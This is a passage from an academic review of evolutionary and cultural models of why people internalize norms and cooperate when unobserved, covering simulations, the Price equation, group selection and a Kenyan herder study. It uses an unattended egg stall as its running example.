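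Each simulation had 500 groups of 16 people and ran for 30,000 generations, with forty rounds of collective action per generation. Gavrilets and Richerson had tried nine combinations of v₁ and v₂, the values the group's norm puts on contributing and punishing. Kido and Takezawa tried 121, varying each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 25 runs per combination.

They first left conformity out. Where the value placed on punishing was high enough for internalization to evolve, the average w settled between 0.2 and 0.4, more than 80 per cent of people contributed, and 30 to 50 per cent punished. On the finer grid, placing too high a value on contributing could prevent cooperation. Cooperation evolved reliably when v₁ and v₂ were both 0.5, but when v₁ was 1 and v₂ stayed at 0.5, internalization didn't spread and only about 3 per cent of people contributed.

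Kido and Takezawa suggest that free riders exploit people who internalize the norm of contributing. In the ten-player game, this could happen if v₁ is 1 and v₂ is 0.5. A person then contributes without outside pressure at a weight of 0.41, but needs a weight above 0.5 to punish five free riders. Someone with a weight of 0.45 would contribute every round without punishing the free riders. If v₁ is also 0.5, people need a weight above 0.58 to contribute without outside pressure, so as weights rise, they become willing to punish five free riders before they become willing to contribute without it.

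The average weights don't show that, where punishment supported cooperation, the population was split between "vigilantes", who had strongly internalized the norm, and selfish people who contributed to avoid fines. In the 2017 simulations, most people had intermediate weights. The typical member of such a society therefore differs between the two sets of results, even though the models are nearly the same.

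Kido and Takezawa then let the conformity weight evolve, starting close to zero. It stayed very small, and the other results hardly changed. This is expected if only collective action affects fitness. A conformist in a group of free riders acts just as a selfish person would, so gains nothing by conforming. In an unpoliced group of contributors, the conformist contributes while the selfish person keeps the 0.7.

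The third version started with people who had already become conformists for other reasons. Conformity weights started at 0.3 on average and varied widely. People now cooperated under a much broader range of norms. With v₁ at 1 and v₂ at 0.5, where cooperation had failed before, more than 70 per cent contributed. Even when the norm placed no value on contributing or punishing, about 60 per cent contributed.

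The simulations ended in one of two kinds of society:

| Average across runs | Supported by punishment | Supported by conformity |
|---|---|---|
| People who contribute | 86% | 39% |
| People who punish | 48% | 10% |
| Conformity weight | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Conformity supports contributing better than it supports punishing. Punishing takes effort and brings the punisher no immediate return, so it rarely becomes common enough, or stays common long enough, for conformists to keep it going. Cooperation that rests on conformity is also fragile. When Kido and Takezawa had cooperative groups of this kind play another forty rounds, cooperation did not reliably last.

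Populations often moved from cooperation sustained by conformity to cooperation sustained by internalized norms and punishment. In one run with v₁ at 1 and v₂ at 0.5, conformity sustained cooperation for about 300 generations with hardly any punishment. Cooperation then fell to around 50 per cent, while a few groups appeared in which everyone contributed and punished. After about 2,000 generations, internalization and punishment rose sharply, and by generation 2,500 almost every group was cooperating and conformity had nearly disappeared. Kido and Takezawa compare conformity to scaffolding. It made some groups much more cooperative than others, which allowed the taste for punishing to spread.

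In Henrich and Boyd's model, conformity sustains punishment permanently, whereas in Kido and Takezawa's, the two rarely last long together. Kido and Takezawa suggest that this is because their model includes both genetic and cultural evolution. It may matter as much that conformity has no other use during their simulations, even though its usefulness for other things is the reason it starts high. If people still needed to copy the majority to learn when to plant, selection could preserve conformity after punishment took over.

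The results also depend on each generation starting with random choices. If the odds are even, about 23 per cent of the 500 groups of 16, or more than a hundred, will start with ten or more contributors. Conformity can then pull these groups towards full cooperation. When Kido and Takezawa instead had children start with their parents' behaviour, cooperation could not emerge once free riding was established, because conformity kept people free riding. Children learn a great deal from their parents, so this is a serious weakness in the account of how cooperation began.

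### A conscience that follows the group

Odouard and colleagues also treat internalization as conformity, but they don't assume that it is useful for anything else. They ask whether it can make people cooperate when nobody is looking. In each round of their model, each person knows their chance p of being seen, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so on average half of all actions go unseen. The group divides the benefit of its members' contributions among everyone it hasn't caught free riding. Excluding free riders doesn't lower the payoffs of those who do it, so the second-order free rider problem doesn't arise.

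Let b̄ be the size of a share in the previous round, c what a contributor gives up, and q a person's propensity to cooperate. Apart from occasional mistakes, the person contributes when

p·b̄ ≥ (1 − q)c.

Someone with q = 0 contributes only if the expected loss from getting caught not contributing outweighs the sacrifice, while someone with q = 1 always contributes. An internalizer's q moves gradually towards 1 while most of the group cooperates, and towards 0 when most of it doesn't.

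Suppose c is 1 and each contribution creates a benefit of 3.5. If b̄ is 2, a calculating person with q = 0 contributes when the chance of being seen is at least 0.5. Someone with q = 0.6 contributes when that chance is at least 0.2. At the egg stall, where the chance of being seen might be 0.1, a customer would need a q of at least 0.8 to pay.

A group of calculators can sustain cooperation. Half of them contribute, which creates 1.75 per member. The others free ride only because they are unlikely to be seen that round, so the group excludes just an eighth of its members, and each remaining member receives 1.75/0.875 = 2, as before. But if this share, b̄, ever falls below 1.5, fewer than a third contribute in the next round, the share shrinks further and cooperation collapses.

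If each contribution creates only 3.25, calculators can't sustain any cooperation by themselves. Now suppose 10 per cent of the group are internalizers who always contribute. The share can settle at about 2.03, with 56 per cent of people contributing. Only 10 of those 56 points come from the internalizers. The rest come from calculators, who have more to lose by being caught when the shares are large. (This is a rough calculation that leaves out mistakes, individual learning and competition between groups.)

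Odouard and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of two quite different models, one with 60 groups that sometimes fought each other and one with groups that competed for land on a grid. Internalizers started at 2 per cent of the population, and comparison runs started with 2 per cent unconditional cooperators instead. Cooperation failed with or without internalizers when contributions created little benefit, and succeeded either way when they created a lot. When the benefit was in between, at roughly 3 to 3.5 times what the contributor gave up, internalizers usually at least doubled the amount of cooperation beyond what mistakes alone would produce. They made the most difference when they averaged only about 10 per cent of the population.

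Selection keeps internalizers rare because they earn less than calculators when cooperation is common. In the example with b̄ at 2, an internalizer who always contributes earns 1 per round. A calculator earns 1 in the rounds when being seen is likely and averages 1.5 in the others, for an overall average of 1.25. In a group of free riders, the internalizer's q falls to 0 and the two earn the same. Internalizers can then become more common by chance, up to about a third of the population, but they benefit no one while they follow a norm of free riding. Once they begin to cooperate, their numbers fall. Cooperation eventually falls too, and the cycle can start again.

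Groups with many internalizers had more extreme levels of cooperation, high or low, but not a higher average, because internalizers push a group further in whichever direction most of it is already going. Even when cooperation is very low overall, some groups happen to have more of it than others, and internalizers widen the gap. The most cooperative groups then outcompete their neighbours and spread. This seems to be how internalizers started upswings after long slumps in the grid model. For a random moment during a slump, the chance that the whole slump lasted more than 3,000 rounds was 33 per cent without internalizers and 3 per cent with them. The effect was much weaker in the other model, perhaps because migrants could go to any group, so differences between groups faded faster.

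Internalizers also made cooperation last longer. In the model with fighting groups, a group in which most people cooperated stayed that way 96 per cent of the time if more than a fifth of its members were internalizers, and 76 per cent of the time otherwise.

Most of the extra cooperation in this account comes from people who still free ride when they are unlikely to be caught. In the rough calculation, 56 per cent of people contribute overall, but only the 10 per cent who have internalized the norm contribute when the chance of being seen is close to zero. The model can therefore explain why a few customers pay on the empty road and why their presence makes the others behave better on market day, but not why most people would pay on both days.

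### When groups break up

Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about conformity. People in their model inherit from their parents a habit of either helping or not helping the group. They form new groups at random, and those with a gene for conformity then adopt a habit according to how common it is. If x is the share of helpers in the group, the chance that a conformist becomes a helper is

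x⁵/(x⁵ + (1 − x)⁵).

In a group of five, a conformist has a 12 per cent chance of adopting helping if two members help and an 88 per cent chance if three do. If 20 per cent of the population are helpers, only about 6 per cent of randomly formed groups will have a majority of helpers, so conformity works against helping in nearly every group. If everyone were a conformist, one round of copying would reduce the share of helpers from 20 per cent to less than 8 per cent.

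In the simulations, helping died out when people favoured copying the majority, even though it gave others a hundred times what the helper lost. With the same numbers, helping took over when people copied group members at random. Conformity encouraged helping only once more than half the population already helped.

Lehmann and Feldman also tested a form of the exaptation idea by giving conformity a small unrelated advantage. Conformity then spread, and helping disappeared faster. When they gave the same advantage to a habit of copying a single leader, helping spread from 1 per cent of the population to everyone, in groups of 1,000. Copying a leader doesn't put a rare habit at a disadvantage, because the leader is as likely to be a helper as anyone else, but it still makes group members alike.

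Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, trace the disagreement to Lehmann and Feldman's assumption that every group breaks up each generation and everyone mixes together. A group that happens to have many helpers does well, but its children scatter into groups where helpers are rare, and conformity turns most of the conformists among them into non-helpers. If the group stayed together, conformity would preserve helping there, and the habit could spread as the group outlasted its rivals or neighbours copied it. Odouard and colleagues likewise attribute their different results to lasting groups, and also to punishment, which Lehmann and Feldman leave out.

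Human groups don't dissolve completely every generation, so Lehmann and Feldman's model, which assumes they do, is a poor guide to whether conformity can preserve cooperation. Their result is more useful for understanding how cooperation starts, because even in a lasting group, conformity suppresses helping until something else makes helping common. Boyd and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen by accident. For example, a lakeside village might have a few low-status fishermen who cooperate with each other. If the weather changes and fish become the main food, other villagers will copy the fishermen to learn how to fish, and may pick up their cooperative habits too.

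Kido and Takezawa's simulations don't depend on such accidents, because random first choices produce many cooperative groups in every generation. If children instead inherit their parents' behaviour, as in Lehmann and Feldman's model, established free riding persists in both models.

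## Explanations that need no evolved capacity to internalize

Most of the models so far explain how an inherited tendency to care about norms or to copy others could spread. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich made a general case for such a tendency in 2011. They argued that once groups had norms, people who broke them risked losing their reputation or their partners, so selection favoured those who learned the local rules quickly and wanted to follow them. They call the result a "norm psychology". Sceptics think people would often follow norms when no one is watching, such as by paying for the eggs on the empty road, even without a norm psychology.

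### Caution

In practice, instrumental compliers have to guess whether anyone is watching, contrary to the puzzle's assumption that they always know. The road may look empty while the farmer's daughter is in the barn, and a stranger met on a journey may become a neighbour next year.

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) models people who don't know whether they will meet a partner again. Pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes 1 from the cooperator and gives b to the partner. Some pairs meet only once, while others play T rounds on average. Each person sees an unreliable clue about whether the encounter is one-off or repeated, then either defects throughout or plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

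Suppose the partner plays tit for tat. If the pair meet only once, cooperating leaves a person 1 worse off than defecting. If they keep meeting, a cooperator gets (b − 1)T, while a defector gets b once and nothing afterwards. With r as the chance that they keep meeting, cooperating is better on average if

r(b − 1)(T − 1) > 1.

If b is 3 and T is 10, r must exceed only 1/18, or about 6 per cent, so someone who is 90 per cent sure of never seeing the partner again should still cooperate. If T is 5, r must exceed 12.5 per cent. When the partner may defect, the left-hand side shrinks in proportion to the chance that they cooperate, so the possibility of meeting again is no reason to cooperate in a population of defectors.

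Delton and colleagues simulated 500 agents over 10,000 generations. At first, agents cooperated only when they thought an encounter would probably be repeated, but their chance of cooperating when they thought otherwise could evolve. When b was 3 and half of all encounters were repeated, agents who expected never to meet again were wrong 16 per cent of the time. They evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the encounters they expected not to be repeated when T was 5, and in 96 per cent when T was 10. With better clues, they were wrong only 7 per cent of the time but still cooperated in 47 per cent of such encounters when T was 10.

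These agents couldn't take into account how sure they were. In a second set of simulations, the strength of evidence that agents needed before treating an encounter as repeated could evolve. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. They defected in the one-shot encounters with the clearest clues that they were one-shot. Caution therefore makes people generous to many strangers, but it lets them cheat when the evidence is good enough.

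Delton and colleagues expect similar reasoning to apply to whether anyone is watching. The strength of this reasoning depends on how bad it is to be caught. In the public goods game with three punishers, a free rider who wrongly thinks that nobody is watching is only 0.05 worse off than a contributor. Suppose instead that a free rider who is caught also loses the trust of partners, for a total loss of 7. When one round in ten is unobserved, instrumental compliers gain 0.07 per round, but they lose that gain if they mistake just one in eighty observed rounds for unobserved ones.

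A customer who pays only out of caution should take the eggs without paying if they are emigrating tomorrow, whereas one who has internalized honesty should still pay. But caution may also explain why people evolved a motive to pay that no longer involves any calculation. In the first set of simulations, agents cooperated even when they believed they would never see the partner again, and people with such a motive might also pay on their last day. A better test is whether people feel equally bound by rules that have nothing to do with helping a partner, such as food taboos. A norm psychology would cover these rules, but a motive that evolved to protect valuable relationships would not obviously cover them.

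Matthew Zefferman, who defends an evolved norm psychology, objected in 2014 that cooperating is not always best in a repeated relationship. The best behavior depends on what other people do, and many arrangements can be stable, so people do better by learning the local one. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, defend the original result. They add that reputation, which the simulations left out, would have given people even more reason to be generous.

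### Punishing for profit

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes simulations in which punishing free riders is profitable. Many theorists have thought that people must punish on principle, because punishers do worse than second-order free riders. In the simulations, agents interact in groups of 5 to 25. A contributor gives up 1 and provides b to every member, including themselves. Punishing a free rider takes 1 from the punisher and 0.9 from the free rider. Agents remember who has punished them and always contribute when a past punisher is in the group.

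If b is 0.8, a punisher gives up 1 to punish and gets back 0.8 each time the punishment leads the offender to contribute, so two such contributions more than make up for the loss. In some simulations, a pair could expect to meet 50 times. When group membership kept changing, second-order free riders benefited from these contributions only if they were in a group with the punisher.

The chance of punishing could evolve to any value. In one run with groups of five, it rose from 10 per cent to about 20 per cent, which gave a free rider a 59 per cent chance of being punished by at least one of the other four. Punishment would take 0.72 from a free rider on average (4 × 0.2 × 0.9), more than the 0.2 lost by contributing, so agents did better to contribute from the start. About 90 per cent did so even when nobody present had ever punished them. When the researchers removed agents' memory of who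 had punished them, punishment almost disappeared and only 2 or 3 per cent contributed.

Krasnow and Delton argue that the second-order free rider problem arises because earlier models treated everyone as either a punisher or a non-punisher. If everyone is slightly inclined to punish, somebody usually will, and nobody has to punish often. In groups of twenty, a 10 per cent chance of punishing each free rider kept contributions above 90 per cent.

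This weakens one argument for an evolved taste for punishing on principle, but it doesn't explain why anyone would pay on the empty road, since the model has no unobserved rounds. The agents also can't punish contributors, whereas real communities sometimes punish people for being too generous or for breaking rules that benefit nobody. Defenders of norm psychology can reply that fining someone for eating a forbidden food gets the punisher no useful work. It would help to know whether people punish a stranger who is about to leave for good, because people who have internalized a norm of punishing should do so and people who punish for profit should not.

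### Learning to care about rules

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes denies that humans inherit mental mechanisms specialized for norms, though she accepts that norms are essential to human cooperation and that people can find following them rewarding in itself. In her view, genes provide a greater general capacity to learn and remember, a tendency to notice faces and voices, and a stronger response to approval. Children use these to learn the local rules. They also learn from other people how to think in terms of rules and to feel guilt or shame about breaking them. Reading is likewise important in many societies and takes specialized skills, but humans invented it too recently to have evolved a capacity for it.

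She gives the example of a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for the smiles. Eventually the sensation of standing up becomes pleasant in itself, because smiles have so often followed it. A customer could come to enjoy paying for eggs in the same way.

On this simple version of the account, private honesty wears off with practice, and sooner in people who are good at telling when they are alone. Suppose that approval is worth 1, the eggs are worth 0.7 and someone sees nine payments out of ten. Customers who don't distinguish between seen and unseen payments gain 0.2 on average from paying, so they go on paying everywhere. Customers who treat the empty road as a separate case lose 0.7 every time they pay there, and should gradually stop.

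The evolutionary puzzle remains even if Heyes is right. If children learn their internalization weight, w, from parents and neighbours instead of inheriting it, the replicator equation still applies, and people with a low weight still end up with more resources. But a society that stopped teaching its children to care about rules could lose a learned capacity in a generation, though not a genetic one. A learned capacity would also be harder for selection to remove, because the general learning behind it serves so many other purposes.

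Heyes mainly criticizes a theory that Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich published in 2006. They argued for innate mechanisms on the grounds that norms are universal and important, that children follow them early, and that people follow them for their own sake. Heyes replies that societies with similar problems could arrive at norms independently, and that ordinary learning can produce both early compliance and the motive to comply for its own sake. She also points out that people confuse what is common with what is right. Children who hear that a group usually listens to one kind of music will say that a member who listens to another kind is doing something that isn't allowed. This would be surprising if a special mechanism handled obligations.

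Heyes proposes to settle whether children inherit or learn the ability to understand and enforce rules by comparing what they can do with what their surroundings could have taught them. If children who hear little talk about rules develop this ability at the same age as other children, they probably inherit it, but if they develop it later, they probably learn it.

Defenders of norm psychology point to three-year-olds who protest when a puppet plays a game the wrong way, although few parents teach their children to do this. Chudek and Henrich's argument also suggests why an evolved head start in learning norms would be useful, since learning by trial and error is dangerous if a serious offence can get a person expelled. Heyes answers that adults constantly reveal their attitudes without meaning to teach, so the absence of lessons doesn't show that children had nothing to learn from.

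In *"I Should" Versus "I Want To"*, Theriault (2023) asks whether Heyes's account can explain what obligation feels like. A child who enjoys standing up doesn't necessarily feel that they ought to. To explain that feeling, Heyes would have to rely on the concepts and emotions that children later pick up from conversation.

### From shared plans to habits

In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) begins with practical reasoning. Great apes can work out, in effect, "If I want this, I ought to do that." Humans also evolved the ability and desire to share goals, which let them reason, "If we want this, we ought to do that." He suggests that these abilities developed together as our ancestors took up dangerous group activities such as hunting large animals. There is good evidence that they were hunting antelope two million years ago.

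Suppose two people can each hunt or gather plants. If both hunt, they get 4 each. Someone who hunts alone gets nothing, and gathering brings 3 whatever the other person does. Hunting is therefore worthwhile only for someone who is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will hunt too. A shared belief that "we ought to hunt" can provide that confidence. But neither hunter makes a sacrifice by following this rule, because each does best by hunting if the other hunts. At this point, the rule is closer to a convention than to a norm that people must internalize.

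Habit leads people to follow norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Sharing meat, for example, benefits people over the years, and with repetition they stop working out whether it is worth doing each time. Habits are slow to change when the reward disappears, so people who follow a norm out of habit would also follow it when nobody is there to see.

Habit and internalization would lead to different behavior if the farmer put up a sign saying that today's eggs are free. A customer who pays from habit might reach for their purse anyway, while one who values honesty would take the eggs.

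Gonzalez-Cabrera is closer to Chudek and Henrich than Heyes is, because he thinks humans evolved a special capacity for sharing goals. He also cites Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations as evidence that internalization could grow stronger once people could learn norms by reinforcement. But Chudek and Henrich's argument doesn't require a norm to serve a shared goal. For example, a community can enforce a food taboo that nobody can explain, and a newcomer still has good reason to obey it.

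### Teaching or policing

Dutta, Levine and Modica treat internalization as something a group devotes resources to. The group can teach people to feel bad about breaking its rules, or it can watch them and punish offenders. It must decide how much to devote to each.

In their model, each person who is successfully taught becomes an internalizer, at a cost of H to the group. Internalizers feel guilt worth g if they break the rules, and everyone else cares only about resources. The group sets a quota of work, y, and monitors check whether each person has met it. A monitor always notices someone who hasn't, but also gets a false signal about a fraction e of those who have. Anyone reported receives a punishment P, and reporting them costs the monitor kP. Only internalizers are willing to report, and only if kP is no more than g.

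Let a be the share of internalizers. Someone with no conscience meets the quota if the work and the risk of a false report together are no worse than the punishment for doing nothing:

y + aeP ≤ aP.

The group can therefore enforce a quota of at most a(1 − e)P. Guilt makes internalizers willing to do up to g more than the quota.

Suppose half the group are internalizers, g is 1, k is 0.5 and e is 0.1. Monitors will impose a punishment of up to 2, which supports a quota of 0.9. Internalizers do 1.9 units of work and the others do 0.9, for an average of 1.4. Without punishment, internalizers would do 1 unit each and the others nothing, for an average of only 0.5, so most of the benefit of teaching people to care comes from their willingness to report others.

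An extra unit of work costs H/g if the group gets it by teaching more people. Getting it by raising the quota costs

(1 + k)e/(1 − e),

because higher quotas need harsher punishments, which sometimes fall on innocent people. With the numbers above, this is about 0.17. If H is 0.5, punishment is the cheaper method, so the group punishes as harshly as its monitors will tolerate and teaches enough people to keep the monitoring going. If half of those who meet the quota trigger a false signal, the cost of punishment rises to 1.5 and the group relies on conscience alone.

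A group can set different penalties for work and harvest time and change them quickly, but it can't adjust a conscience this way, because people acquire one over years of upbringing and take it into every situation. The group therefore chooses how much to teach according to its most important collective problem. People then bring the same conscience to minor situations, such as littering, laboratory games and unattended egg stalls. A customer may pay for eggs because the village once needed honest people to look after its grain store.

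This leads to the odd prediction that light punishment in a minor situation can mean either that few people care about the norm or that nearly everyone does. Suppose a small project is worth enforcing only up to an average of 0.8 units of work. If 10 per cent of people are internalizers, the group can enforce a quota of only 0.18. If 30 per cent are, it can set a quota of 0.5 and get the remaining 0.3 from the internalizers' extra work. If 80 per cent are, they provide the full 0.8 by themselves and the group doesn't need to punish anyone.

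Dutta, Levine and Modica explain how much internalization a group should want, but they assume that teaching can produce guilt and that the group acts as a single planner. In the example where half the group internalizes, an internalizer does one more unit of work than the others and loses about 0.1 on average by reporting them. Parents who wanted their own children to prosper would keep them away from the lessons, so the group would have to overcome this resistance in every generation.

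If groups really invest in this way, people's consciences should follow changes in the group's main problems within a generation or two. A village that gave up its common grain store, for example, would raise children who were less scrupulous about everything. Chudek and Henrich could accept this and argue that evolution made the teaching easy. Researchers could test that by comparing how hard it is to instil the same tedious behaviour as a rule of the group and as a private routine. If the rule were much easier to instil, this would suggest an inherited readiness for norms, but only if the children tested were too young to have learned that rules are special.

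## Does internalization need competition between groups?

Whether people inherit a conscience or learn one, those who pay for roadside eggs when no one is watching end up with slightly less than neighbours who don't. In several models, internalization spreads despite this loss because groups with many internalizers replace groups with few. Critics doubt that human groups differed enough, or replaced each other often enough, for this to work. Other theorists think the motive to follow norms could have lasted without competition between groups.

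### Losing in every group, gaining overall

Suppose one group of ten people has eight internalizers and another group of ten has two. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 10. Each internalizer gives up 1 unit of fitness and adds 0.5 to the fitness of everyone in their group, including themselves.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalizers now | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
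| Fitness of an internalizer | 13 | 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Fitness of anyone else | 14 | 11 | 11.6 on average |
| Internalizers in the next generation | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

Internalizers do worse than their neighbours in both groups, so their share of each group falls. But their share of the whole population rises, because most of them live in the group that grows faster.

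If the groups are mixed so that each has five internalizers, their fitness is 11.5 and everyone else's is 12.5, so the internalizers' share drops from 50 to 47.9 per cent. Internalizers give as much as before, but both types now benefit equally from what they give.

The advantage is also temporary if the original groups keep growing side by side. If benefits continue to depend on the share of internalizers in each group, internalizers reach about 59 per cent of the population after eight generations and then decline. By then most people live in the first group, where internalizers' share is falling. The motive lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups. For example, a few people might leave to found a new group that happens to consist mostly of internalizers.

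### One equation in two vocabularies

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. For a population divided into groups, it is

w̄Δp = Cov(wⱼ, pⱼ) + E[wⱼΔpⱼ].

Here pⱼ is the share of internalizers in group j, wⱼ is that group's average fitness, and p and w̄ are the same quantities for the whole population. Δ means the change over one generation. The first term on the right is the covariance between a group's fitness and its share of internalizers, which is positive if groups with more internalizers grow faster. The second term is the average change in the share of internalizers within groups, weighted by each group's fitness.

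In the example, the groups' average fitnesses are 13.2 and 10.8, which are 1.2 above and below the overall average of 12. Their shares of internalizers are 0.3 above and below average, so the covariance between fitness and share is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. In each group, the change in the share of internalizers multiplied by the group's fitness is −0.16. Adding the average of these, −0.16, to the covariance gives 0.20, and dividing by 12 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points in the overall share. If internalizers were spread evenly across the groups, the covariance would be zero and only the loss within groups would remain.

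Theorists of kin selection often describe the same arithmetic in different words. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, uses the Price equation to show that altruism spreads if

βB > C.

C is what altruists lose by their own behaviour, B is what anyone would gain by moving from a group with no altruists to a group of only altruists, and β measures how well being an altruist predicts living among altruists. In the example, C is 1 and B is 5. On average, internalizers make up 68 per cent of an internalizer's group and 32 per cent of anyone else's, so β is the difference, 0.36. Internalizers are therefore ahead by 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8, matching the difference between 12.4 and 11.6 in the table.

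This is a general form of Hamilton's rule, which biologists usually apply to relatives. If 80 per cent of the people an altruist helps are full siblings and the rest are unrelated, β is about 0.40. Theorists will calculate the same result whether they attribute the altruist's success to relatedness within groups or to differences between them. The substantive disagreement is about what keeps β high. Henrich points out that a higher β also increases what free riders gain by joining the altruists, so every such model needs something that keeps them out.

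### What makes up for the loss

The explanations of internalization rely on competition between groups to very different degrees.

| What offsets the loss | Examples | If groups didn't compete |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the individual | Simon's docility, Gintis's useful norms | The motive could survive |
| Assortment | Frank's visible conscience, Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* | It could survive while people who share it keep meeting |
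| Punishment within the group | Henrich and Boyd's punishers, supported by conformity | It could survive, but so could harmful norms |
| Replacement of whole groups | Gavrilets and Richerson, Kido and Takezawa | Punishers would lose ground to people who leave punishing to others |

Some models belong in more than one row. Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations require punishment as well as replacement, and Gintis's use competition between groups mainly to determine which norms people acquire besides the useful ones. Competition could therefore be essential for explaining why norms tend to help the group, but not why people internalize them.

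### Migrants keep their genes but can change their norms

Replacement works only if groups differ. Geneticists measure how much they differ with F_ST, the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. For a trait that people either have or lack, in groups of equal size,

F_ST = Var(pⱼ)/[p(1 − p)].

F_ST is 0 when all groups have the same share and 1 when each group is uniform but the groups differ. In the example it is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, the same as β. Beheim and Bell (2024) explain in *Why cultural distance can promote* that when each altruist loses a fixed amount c and provides a fixed total benefit b, altruism spreads if F_ST exceeds c/b, which is 0.2 here.

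Suppose the two groups exchange a tenth of their members. If the migrants keep their type, as they would if it were genetic, the shares become 74 and 26 per cent and F_ST falls to 0.23. A second exchange reduces it to 0.15, and internalizers can no longer gain overall. If the migrants instead adopt local norms in proportion to how common they are, F_ST stays at 0.36 however many people move.

Genetic differences are especially hard to maintain in large groups. When the only forces at work are migration at rate m and chance differences in who has children, relatedness in groups of N settles at

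(1 − m)²/[1 + m(2 − m)(N − 1)].

With 2 per cent migration, relatedness is about 0.2 in groups of 100 and 0.02 in groups of 1,000. Boyd and colleagues simulated a cultural alternative in which each of two norms brought higher payoffs where it was already common. When people strongly tended to copy those with higher payoffs, relatedness stayed at about 0.8 even in very large groups, because newcomers soon found it worthwhile to follow the local norm.

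### Surveys and herders

In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries, using answers to the World Values Survey to measure culture. On average, about 8 per cent of the variation in answers was between countries, compared with about 0.5 per cent of genetic variation. By the c/b rule, a norm that varied as much as the survey answers could spread if the group gained 12.5 times what the individual lost, whereas for a gene the group would have to gain 200 times what the individual lost.

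The comparison supports selection among groups with different norms more than selection for genes that make people care about norms. If the internalization weight, w, is genetic, the smaller figure applies. Henrich's answer, which is also the idea behind norm psychology, is that selection favours such genes once groups have norms. Competition between groups would then have helped to create the norms, but the genes would spread because they benefited individuals.

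Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, looked for signs of such competition among herders in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people from nine clans of the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, on subjects from family life to cattle raiding. Nearly all of them also judged sixteen scenarios in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group, and each participant heard about only one of these. (For the Turkana, the stranger could also come from the same or a different territory.)

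F_ST, a measure of cultural difference between groups, was between 0.002 and 0.058 for clans and territories within an ethnic group, and between 0.087 and 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups. People recognized fewer obligations to strangers from culturally distant groups. Raising F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that someone would endorse cooperation. Geographic distance had no significant effect of its own, but its 0.93 correlation with F_ST makes the two hard to separate. Differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best and were less closely correlated with geographic distance (0.63).

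These results fit a history of competition between cultural groups, but they test it less precisely than they appear to. Handley and Mathew assigned the same F_ST, the average over all six pairs of ethnic groups, to everyone who judged a stranger from an unspecified other ethnic group. The analysis therefore mostly compares obligations within an ethnic group with obligations outside it. The opposite pattern appeared when they asked some Rendille about the Samburu in particular. The Rendille endorsed cooperation with Samburu strangers more often than with members of another Rendille clan, although they are culturally closer to other Rendille. Handley and Mathew note that the Rendille are militarily weak and depend on Samburu goodwill, and suggest that elders may have shaped these norms by deliberation.

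Raiding among the Turkana is good evidence against the idea that people simply adopt norms that benefit them. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men, so individuals would gain from a norm against raiding other ethnic groups. Yet the prevailing norms encourage these raids, while forbidding raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. However, one group may be unable to end raiding if its neighbours continue.

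The study examines whom norms protect and takes enforcement as given. Turkana warriors who show cowardice on a raid risk a beating and a fine from their age mates, so a warrior can comply to avoid punishment without having internalized the norm.

### When copying the successful favours harm

*Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping* (Lehmann, Feldman and Foster, 2008) questions whether cultural learning generally favours cooperation. Groups in its models have a fixed size, unlike the two groups in the example above. Helping lets neighbours have more children, who then compete with the helper's own children for places in the group. With purely genetic inheritance, this competition exactly cancels the advantage of living among other helpers.

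Culture can make helping easier or harder to evolve. Suppose helping affects how many children people have, and each person copies a single group leader with probability t. In very large groups, relatedness is then t². If t is 0.7 and half of each generation moves away, helping spreads when it gives others more than about 2.4 times what the helper loses. But Lehmann and Feldman found that the helping made possible by copying leaders does little to spread a gene for copying them, so the copying would have to evolve for some other reason.

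The outcome is very different if helping affects only wealth and people copy the wealthy, because someone who gives money away makes their neighbours richer, and others then copy the neighbours. Contact with other groups relieves this competition less than migration does, because a child who moves away stops competing at home, while an outsider can copy a habit without anybody leaving. In groups of ten where people look outside their group one time in ten, no habit that makes its holder poorer can spread by helping neighbours, but one that harms neighbours can spread if it takes about twenty times as much from them in total as from its holder.

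Boyd and colleagues reply that they never claimed that every form of cultural learning favours cooperation. Their argument is about norms that people support with punishment or reputation, so that following a norm benefits individuals once it is common. Lehmann and colleagues make the same distinction. In their model, helpers always lose by helping, whereas in Boyd and Richerson's earlier model they lose only while they are rare. Much of the dispute is therefore about which behaviour the models describe. The distinction matters for internalization because punishment can make it profitable to pay for eggs on market day, but not on the empty road where nobody is watching.

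Boyd and colleagues found that a self-supporting norm can stay confined to the group where it began, because people who try it elsewhere do badly. It spreads if groups without it fail more often, or if people copy mainly from a few neighbouring groups, which can then adopt it one after another. In one simulation, groups without the norm had a 1.5 per cent chance of failing each year, and groups in which everyone followed it had no chance of failing. At those rates, by a rough calculation, a norm that starts in one group out of fifty would take about 260 years to reach half of them.

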